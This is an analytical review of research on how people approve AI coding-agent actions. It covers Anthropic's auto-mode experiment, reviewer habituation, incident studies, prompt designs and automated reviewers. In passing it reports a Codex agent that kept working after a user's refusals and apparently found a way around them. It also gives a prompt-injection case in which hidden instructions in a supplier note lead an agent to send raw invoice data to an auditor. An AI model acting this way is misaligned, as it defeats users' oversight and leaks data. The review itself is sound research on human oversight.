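On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and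 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
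|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person who answers every prompt therefore raises the share by 0.6 percentage points.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model.

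Testers also refused less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so their odds of refusal fell to about a quarter. Auto mode's rate stayed level. In the app-store experiment, 50 unchanging warnings cut students' odds of refusing a risky app by almost exactly the same factor. The close match is partly luck, because Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the early testers had seen or how far beyond 50 the late ones were. The decline is still the best evidence so far for the prediction that detection falls over a session. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether detection recovers after a break.

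However, students in the app store began by refusing 87% of risky apps, while the testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143. Repetition within the session therefore explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They may have been used to similar dialogs from earlier work, may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to care. The students had passed a quiz on what to refuse, but nobody had told the testers to look for anything.

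### Weaknesses of the experiment

Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the result to justify a decision it had already made. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it makes the missing details more important. Anthropic doesn't list the commands in its post or describe the testers' experience with coding agents, and it calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart's caption. Anthropic also decided for itself that the commands were "clearly dangerous". Deleting a folder may look harmless to someone working in an environment that will be thrown away an hour later.

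The testers had no stake in the code. By Herley's reasoning, they had nothing to gain from reading the prompts, and refusing may only have delayed the task they were paid to finish. Real stakes would probably have made them more careful, as in the browser experiment, where people who logged in to their own bank accounts overrode fewer warnings. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Even if real stakes tripled the refusal rate, people would catch 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of what auto mode caught, so the finding that auto mode catches more is more reliable than the size of the gap.

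The planted commands may also have been easier for a model to recognize than real dangers are. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and the text the researchers swapped in may have been unrelated to the task, whereas real dangerous actions often arise from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions from the company's own sessions. The sample is small, but it suggests that the experiment's 11% miss rate is not far too low.

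Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether some people are consistently more careful than others. One tester in seven may have been careful enough to refuse every dangerous command, or every tester may have had a one-in-seven chance of noticing any given one. The app-store data make the first explanation more plausible, because lasting differences between students mattered more than the number of warnings. If so, some people review well and would lose protection by handing the decision to a model that misses 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

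For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Someone who clicks quickly sees more prompts in an hour, so quick clickers may have been more common among those who met the danger late. The late group was also fairly small. If refusal rates between the two stages lay between 17% and 5%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that the late group's share was at most

(17 − 13.6) / (17 − 5) = 28%,

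or about 300 testers. The 5% then rests on about 15 refusals, or fewer if the group was smaller.

The most important missing figure is how often testers refused harmless prompts. A detection rate means little without it, because a reviewer who refuses at random also refuses some dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were almost six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in the session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. By then, three of every five refusals of dangerous commands might have happened whatever the prompt contained.

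No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison is a study by Yan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Yan's study, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task had a participant's explicit approval. This agrees with Anthropic's result about people, though in a different setting.

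Outside reaction to Anthropic's post has focused more on the model's figure than on the human one. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't stay safe. He points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

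Anthropic also looked at real sessions, where users had something to lose. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

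These sessions had real stakes, unlike the experiment, but users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The auto-mode group's percentage could also be lower because of how sessions were flagged. If the monitoring flags a session because auto mode blocked something, that group will contain more sessions in which no harm happened.

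### Approval rates for commands and plans

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, so the share of prompts refused had fallen by more than half. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted actions. Some of the people who refused most often may have switched to auto mode, which had been available since March. Anthropic may also have changed how it counted.

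Anthropic writes that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively", but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This weakens the inference, because careful users would also approve almost everything if nearly all requests were harmless. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Anthropic contrasts this figure with how people respond to plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. This shows that people who use the product do not accept whatever it puts in front of them. It doesn't show that they read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of all proposed steps and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. The user would then reject

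1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of plans with 16 steps. The same person, applying the same standard with the same care, would produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command because the user may have reasons unrelated to safety, such as thinking the approach is clumsy, wanting to add a requirement, or having left something out of the instructions. Users see the plan in ordinary language before the agent has done the work, and can correct it with one sentence. They see a command as code in the middle of the task, when refusing it interrupts work they have already agreed to. A fair comparison would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others.

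Even so, the contrast gives some support to the prediction that people examine questions more closely when there are fewer of them and each matters more. If users had also rejected only 3% of plans, that would have been evidence against the prediction.

### Users who stop the prompts

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for Bash, the program that runs shell commands. According to Anthropic, that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

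Some of these rules remove nearly all protection. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can, so a rule that allows Python offers little more protection. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the percentages are of all users or only of those with an allow-rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are only of those with a rule, about 24% of all users had a very broad one, so such rules are common either way.

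In addition, 62% of users had at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 62% includes both users who once clicked "don't ask again" for running tests and users who run every session without prompts. The 25% is more informative because in those sessions a person would normally see no prompts from the start.

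These figures give some support to the prediction that people seek permanent grants as they answer more prompts. But the figures come from all users at one point in time. To test the prediction, Anthropic would have to track whether the same people choose broader grants as they answer more prompts.

The approval rate covers only the prompts that remain after all this. Users approve 97% of them, even though these prompts are presumably less routine and the users who still see them are presumably more interested in answering.

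### How experienced users supervise

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant it more freedom. Yet interruptions also become more frequent with experience, rising from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text.

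Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users changing how they supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something seems unusual. If that is right, people may be paying more attention than a low refusal rate at prompts suggests, because some of their attention has moved away from the prompts.

At least part of the rise may have simpler explanations. A user who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Turning off the prompts would raise the interruption rate even if the user objected to the same actions. Longer turns would also raise it, since each contains more actions to object to. People who are still using the product after hundreds of sessions are a selected group, and they may have worked this way from the beginning. Anthropic notes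 that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the move to automatic approval may come from users changing the setting to what they already preferred.

Interrupting also protects less against harms that can't be undone. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it and restore the old version, but stopping an agent that has just uploaded a password file doesn't undo the upload. The study counted interruptions, not the dangers that users caught or missed, so it can't show whether experienced users are safer.

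### Reports of what went wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them were problem reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of the 290, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

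Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often in what users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Six cases involved both problems.

Some approval prompts are so uninformative that a user could read every character and still not know which files would change. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code `setup.py` contains. To replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a one-line script that chained together a test for the file, an error message, the replacement and a search. The same prompt let the user approve all future uses of the replacement command.

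Prompts can also drive people to turn off other protections. Some products run commands in a sandbox and, if a command fails, ask to run it again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues write that these repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

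We can't calculate rates from these counts because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People post about dramatic losses more than small ones, and someone who carelessly approved a deletion may blame the agent and leave out the approval, which would make the count of 105 too low. Automatic approval may appear often simply because many people use it. The labeling also adds some uncertainty, since the researchers analyzed 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

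The reports also show much harm that an attentive user couldn't prevent, because a person can't refuse an action that never produces a prompt. The software around the model contributed to 218 cases, for example by blocking a file-reading tool while leaving the agent free to read the same file with a shell command.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others about the same topics. The 107 who did not rule out having seen an agent ask for permission answered questions about their own habits, including these:

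| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more rights more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Nearly half of the survey respondents (47.7%) say that they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' detection rate of 13.6%. The two groups were different people, but if the same share of testers had read the planted command carefully, and only they had refused it, fewer than three in ten careful readers would have noticed the danger (13.6 / 47.7). Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or reading often isn't enough, or the testers cared less than people do at work. One third of respondents admit to having become less careful, which Salerno and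 colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

Interview participants gave several reasons for approving requests carelessly. One had at first worried about permissions but stopped caring once the requests looked alike, which fits habituation. Another found checking and approving each request exhausting. A participant with three hours to deliver a piece of work would not read anything, only test whether the result ran. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. The last two had weighed the time checking took against its benefit, so a more noticeable prompt would probably not have changed what they did.

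The participants also describe shortcuts that resemble those of Android users. They ask whether the action fits the task, whether it stays inside the project folder and whether they could undo it. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to allow an agent to read than to grant other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. This caution works well against accidental deletion but less well against leaks, which begin with reading. In Zhong's collection, leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Most survey respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but they can only refuse if they notice that a request involves such data.

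One participant refused several requests from Codex while it was debugging. Eventually, Codex stopped asking and kept working. The participant thought it had found a way around the refusals but couldn't tell whether it was staying within the limits they were meant to set. An agent may legitimately try another approach after a refusal, but a user who sees that refusals have no effect has one more reason to stop reading the prompts.

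These findings are all self-reported. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. The survey offered fixed answers taken from the interviews, and it is easier to agree with a listed habit than to describe one. The survey is therefore better evidence of which reasons people recognize than of how often they act on them.

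### Drift in the review of finished code

Many teams have a later check that could catch what gets past the prompts. An agent submits its code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person reviews before the project adopts them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether reviewers become less demanding as they see more of this code. The study used a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, covering 207 days between January and July 2025. It selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total.

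The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared earlier with later ones:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people left comments without approving the code or formally asking for changes. That is one reason these approval rates are much lower than the 97% for command prompts.

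Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the extremes, while the number of comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval followed the same trend but rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Averaging the first five tenths and the last five gives almost the same result, 29.3% and 36.7%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

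Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more would be the right response. All four main agents in the data received updates in 2025. The researchers offer several checks against the improved-code explanation, but none is strong.

Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so it is unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. But better agent code would also raise approval for agents and not for people. The size of the pull requests stayed about the same, which doesn't rule this out, because code can get better without getting shorter.

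In a further check that separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. If the code had improved for everyone over the months, approval should have risen with the date too. However, each person's experience and the date increase together, and half of the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. The check also doesn't rule out that reviewers saw better code because their teams learned over time which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

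Reviewers may have written fewer comments because they put in less effort, or because they found less to criticize. Those whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and write less, however careful the inspection. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but this is also unclear evidence about effort, because most of that time may have been time the pull request spent waiting.

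Another possible cause, which the researchers don't discuss, is that people often review the same pull request several times, commenting first and approving at the end. The first reviews in someone's record are then more likely to be comments that start a discussion, and the last ones are more likely to be approvals. This could explain some of the difference between the first and last tenths, but less of the difference between the two halves.

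*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) looks more closely at the comments. It uses the same reviews as the earlier paper and shares two of its three authors with it, so it is not an independent replication. It again finds a rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counts equally, and describes the effect as small. The average rise is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the change across reviewers.

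The researchers had expected the language of the comments to deteriorate as well. They measured 10,104 comments for variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code, and whether they requested an action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. Average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as long and specific as before. Reviewers who still read the code but found fewer faults would explain this better than reviewers who had stopped reading. It could also mean that they examined some pull requests as carefully as ever and approved others with little scrutiny.

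The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed in content from their earlier ones by more than a random split of the same comments would produce. But reviewers changed in different directions, and a change of subject would have the same effect as a loss of interest. Contrary to expectation, approval also changed before the comments became more or less specific, so a team watching the wording for early signs of carelessness would probably notice too late.

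According to Yu, Liu and Zhang, the cleanest test of why approval rose would be the defect rate after code is merged. Defects per approved pull request should increase if reviewers had stopped checking the code, but not if the code had improved. The data set does not record these defects.

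## Can a better-designed prompt keep people reading?

A better-designed prompt can keep people reading for a few minutes, but most researchers haven't tested for much longer than that. Making people interact with the key text works much better than showing it in brighter colors, and showing an action's consequences helps people refuse the right requests. Most of these designs also slow down every harmless approval.

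### Drawing the eye to one line

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw users' attention to the one line in a dialog that they need to make a decision. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them the job was to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

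In all, 2,277 people saw one of 12 versions of the dialog. These are the results for five of them:

| Version of the dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could not identify the publisher afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 51% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 32% |
| Moving highlight, then a wait (five seconds in all) | 31% | 60% | 15% |
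| User must swipe the mouse across the publisher's name | 36% | 56% | 26% |
| User must retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, the false name made almost no difference to how often people installed the software. The other versions cut installations from the false publisher by a third or more and had much less effect on installations from Microsoft, so they made people more selective. The improvement for swiping alone was not statistically significant.

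Making people retype the name almost eliminated uninformed installations, but a third of those people still installed the software. Of the 31 who did, 23 could pick out the false name afterward. In pilot tests, people who installed the plugin despite noticing the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, an error of judgment that a more noticeable dialog can't correct.

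A second experiment, with 573 people, varied the permission requested instead of the publisher. The game requested either a website cookie or access to all files and folders on the computer. When the researchers lengthened the forced wait from five seconds to ten, the share who granted access to all files fell from 27% to 19%, but the share who allowed the harmless cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a longer wait seems mostly to make people give up, whatever the dialog contains.

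### What survives repetition

Participants in the first two experiments saw the security dialog only once. To study habituation, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 other people 50 cents each to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and a status line counted the dialogs answered. After two and a half minutes, the "No" button became active, and the status line changed to an instruction to press it to finish the study early.

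This is the experiment in which only 14% of people noticed the new text immediately. In a separate group that saw the same plain dialog 22 times before the change, 13% noticed, so attention had probably reached its lowest point within 22 dialogs. Yellow text on a black background had done well when people saw it once, but here it did little better than the plain dialog, with at most 20% noticing. Between 44% and 74% noticed with the designs that made people wait, swipe or retype.

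Retyping did best, but it had limits. People in that group could press "Yes" only after typing out the text on the status line, which told them to press "No". About a quarter of them typed it and then pressed "Yes" anyway. A few may have had a reason, such as one participant who was enjoying the task and wanted to see how many dialogs they could answer. Most had probably copied the words without acting on what they meant.

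The 2013 experiment habituated everyone, so it couldn't show whether these designs prevent a decline in response or just start from a higher level. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups that saw only a few dialogs before the text changed. Repetition cut the response to a plain dialog to about a third. Some of the designs that delayed people also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

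This is likely because people can learn to look elsewhere until a delayed button works, but they have to look at a line to retype it. Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, calls designs that require retyping "forced-action" attractors because the user decides when the obstacle ends.

Forced interaction takes time. The median time for a swipe fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt, which included learning what to do, to under five seconds with practice. Even then, swiping added three to four seconds to each dialog, or three to four minutes a day for a developer who answers 60 approval prompts. Retyping takes longer, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest keeping it for decisions where a mistake would have severe consequences.

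These designs would be harder to use for an agent's commands than for an installation dialog, where the researchers knew which line mattered. In a 200-character command, the danger may be in a folder name, a web address or a single symbol, and forcing the user to swipe across the whole command would make swiping routine. A host could reliably pick out certain details, such as the recipient of a message or the folder that a command will delete. But when a script runs other code, the danger may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

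The participants also had no way to turn the dialogs off. Someone using a coding agent can click "always allow", and has more reason to if each prompt takes five seconds longer. If a host forced interaction on every prompt, people could catch more of the dangerous actions they were asked about and still let more through overall, because they would see fewer prompts.

### Varying the dialog and checking the answers

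A user who has memorized where to click can approve without reading. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, tried to prevent this in programs that ask users about their situation and then recommend or choose an action. Their polymorphic dialogs kept changing the form of the required answer and deliberately delayed it. This goes further than changing a warning's appearance, which slowed the decline in refusals in the three-week app-store experiment but did not stop it.

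Varying the dialog doesn't stop people from giving false answers to get past it, so Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón also had dialogs warn users that the program would forward their answers to auditors. According to a later paper, *Using reinforcement to strengthen users’ secure behaviors*, people in their study answered more thoughtfully when dialogs varied, and even more so when auditors penalized unreasonable answers.

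Auditing changes the calculation that makes careless approval attractive, because an auditor can penalize a careless answer even when the action is harmless. Suppose a company checks 1% of approvals, and each answer that fails the check costs the employee half an hour of retraining. The expected cost of a careless answer is then

0.01 × 1,800 seconds = 18 seconds,

which is more than the 15 seconds it might take to read the prompt.

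Auditing only works if the auditor can recognize a careless answer. When a user approves a harmless command, careful and careless approvals look the same in the log. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón's dialogs avoided this problem by asking for information that someone could check, but agent hosts usually record only whether the user allowed or denied the action. Auditing also needs someone with time and authority, so it suits a company better than a developer working alone. Employees who fear penalties may refuse anything unfamiliar, because a refusal is easier to defend.

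The later paper proposes rewarding secure behavior instead of penalizing insecure behavior. In its user studies, rewards made people behave more securely, and the improvement did not fade afterward. An employer could likewise reward people who refuse planted dangerous agent requests, as long as it also counted how many harmless ones they refused.

### Making the safe answer the easy one

A designer can steer people toward one answer instead of trying to make them read more. Google did this with Chrome's certificate warning after field data showed that users overrode 70% of the old warnings. The redesigned page has a prominent button to go back and puts the option to proceed behind a less noticeable link. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues report that the redesign raised the share of users who stayed off the sites much more than it improved their understanding of the warning.

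For a browser, that can be a good tradeoff. Leaving a site usually does little harm, while proceeding can be disastrous for a few people. Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* describes Google's view that someone who ignores a real warning could face physical harm or imprisonment. But because most certificate warnings are false alarms, the new design probably turned more people away from harmless sites than from dangerous ones.

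Steering users toward one answer is much harder to justify for an agent's actions if the host can't determine which answer is right. Suppose a redesign makes "Deny" the prominent choice, and users refuse an extra 30% of requests regardless of content. If 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, users stop on average 0.6 more dangerous actions and about 299 more harmless ones, or 499 harmless actions for every dangerous one. This ratio stays the same however strongly the design steers users. Refusing can also cause damage. For example, an agent that has moved half of a database may leave it unusable if the user stops the next command.

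Steering makes more sense for actions that would do great harm if wrongly approved, such as deleting a customer database. The host can steer the user without determining whether the deletion is a mistake, because a wrong approval could lose the company its data and an unnecessary refusal only wastes a minute. Steering would be a poor choice for running tests.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues summarize an earlier study, also co-written by Bravo-Lillo, that had a similar result with several redesigned warnings. The new versions motivated people to respond more safely but didn't help them distinguish high risk from low. Approval prompts rely on the user to make that distinction.

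### Showing what the action leads to

Even a careful reader will approve a dangerous request if nothing in the prompt reveals the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only the summary totals of some invoices to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

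Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that connects these steps. It repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the agent built this file from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user has to decide whether this breaks the restriction, and can open the recorded events behind the statement. A separate monitor supplies the facts, so the prompt doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. This avoids a weakness of Android permission requests, where the developer who wants the permission also supplies the reasons for granting it.

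The researchers compared this prompt with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each prompt. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
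| The same, with the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants approved 37 percentage points more of the legitimate requests than of the unsafe ones when they saw the short description, and 62 points more when they saw the consequence prompt. This is the most direct support so far for the prediction that people answer more selectively when prompts are more informative. Participants also refused more of the legitimate requests (14%, up from 8%), so part of the improvement came from general caution.

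Most of the gain came from showing more information, and the advantage of the new layout is less certain. Compared with the log, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the prompt may have made no difference to safety. The evidence that it saved time is somewhat better, with an interval from almost zero to 11 seconds saved.

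The two simplest prompts did not show the user's restriction. Participants were judging requests against a restriction someone else had set, while people usually approve actions for a task they have described themselves. They may remember their own restriction without seeing it again, in which case the short description would do better than it did here. Repeating the restriction could matter as much as it did in the study after a long session, or when one person approves actions for a colleague.

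The new layout did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the consequence prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. With only 30 decisions per prompt, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

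The prompt also depends on the monitor being right. In the user study, the statements were always correct. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statement may check the history less carefully and could miss dangers they would have found in a plain log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose testing whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements.

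Reviewers who expect trouble half the time are also likely to check more carefully than people at work. Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests. In Anthropic's experiment, where the danger appeared once in a session devoted to other work, people refused 13.6% of the planted commands. The study's sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, too short to show much about habituation. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare.

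The trade-off also changes when dangerous requests are rare. If the results held for 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would stop about 0.6 more dangerous actions. It would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate actions and, based on the median times, take almost five more hours. That could be worthwhile for messages that contain customer data, but hardly for every file an agent edits.

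### Giving a reason before approving

A prompt can show the right facts and still get a reflexive answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes making people think for themselves before they answer. When the stakes are high, the host could ask a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Recording it first would make them less likely to use the agent's answer as a starting point, and would leave a record for later review.

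This position paper contains no experiment. It draws on research into forcing people to think before they accept a computer's advice, and notes early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Such dislike would matter more for an agent than for a laboratory task, because an agent's users can switch to a product that requires less of them.

Requiring users to type a reason does not guarantee that they think about it. A developer could type "needed for the task" 50 times, or copy the agent's own explanation. The people who retyped an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes" show that users may barely register the meaning of a text even as they type it. Writing a reason takes more effort than copying text, because the user has to produce the words, but stock phrases would soon make it just as mechanical.

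Recording one's own view first also suits approving a plan better than approving a single command. A user could write down which folders the agent should need to change before seeing its plan, and any other folder in the plan would then stand out. With a single command, the user often has no view to record because they don't know what the agent will try next.

Asking users for reasons may be more useful in combination with auditing. A colleague can check a reason such as "The folder contains only compiled files", but a click on "Allow" gives them nothing to examine. Users who know that nobody will read their reasons also have little incentive to write good ones.

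An experiment could separate the effect of thinking from the effect of delay. One group of approvers would state a reason before deciding, a second would state it afterward, and a third would spend the same time typing something unrelated. If the first group refused more planted dangerous requests than the others without refusing more harmless ones, that would be good evidence for the proposal.

Mitchell and colleagues don't expect a single change to the interface to solve the problem. Among other measures, they suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and canaries, which are errors that an organization plants to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed canary could trigger a break or further training. Reviewers would also see bad requests more often. If 2 of 1,000 real requests are dangerous and the organization adds 10 planted ones, the share they should refuse rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.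 Reviewers might then look more closely, or they might learn that anything suspicious is probably a test. The researchers warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

### From five minutes to several weeks

Nobody has tested swipe-or-retype prompts or consequence prompts on people who answer dozens of prompts a day for weeks. The participants who had to swipe or retype worked for five minutes, and those who saw the consequence prompt made 12 decisions. The app-store experiment lasted three weeks, but its students saw only 71 warnings on average. A swipe that still worked after 22 dialogs may become automatic after 2,000, and users may learn to skip a consequence statement that has always been reassuring. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in people's ordinary work for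 at least a month, and record how many of these requests people refuse and how many people turn the prompts off.

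## Can software decide in the user's place?

Software can take over most approval decisions, and in the tests so far it has blocked more dangerous actions than typical users did. It still misses some, and nearly all the figures for coding agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Researchers first tried to predict how a user would answer each prompt. The automated reviewers in today's coding agents instead judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it.

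### Predicting a phone user's answers

Android reuses a person's first answer to a runtime prompt even when the situation has changed. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the answer to each request separately. For about a month in 2016, 131 people used phones with a modified version of Android. Roughly once a day, the phone picked something an app had just accessed and asked whether the person would have allowed it. Participants gave 4,224 answers, 60% of them refusals.

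The researchers' model predicted an answer from the kind of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often the person had refused similar requests. It started from other people's answers and then learned from the person's own. The researchers calculated how often different policies would have matched what people wanted:

| Policy | Median accuracy | Prompts per person |
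|---|---|---|
| Allow everything once the app is installed | 25% | 0 |
| Ask on first use, then repeat the answer | 85% | 12 |
| Predict from other people's answers only | 67% | 0 |
| Predict after asking the person as well | 97% | 12 |

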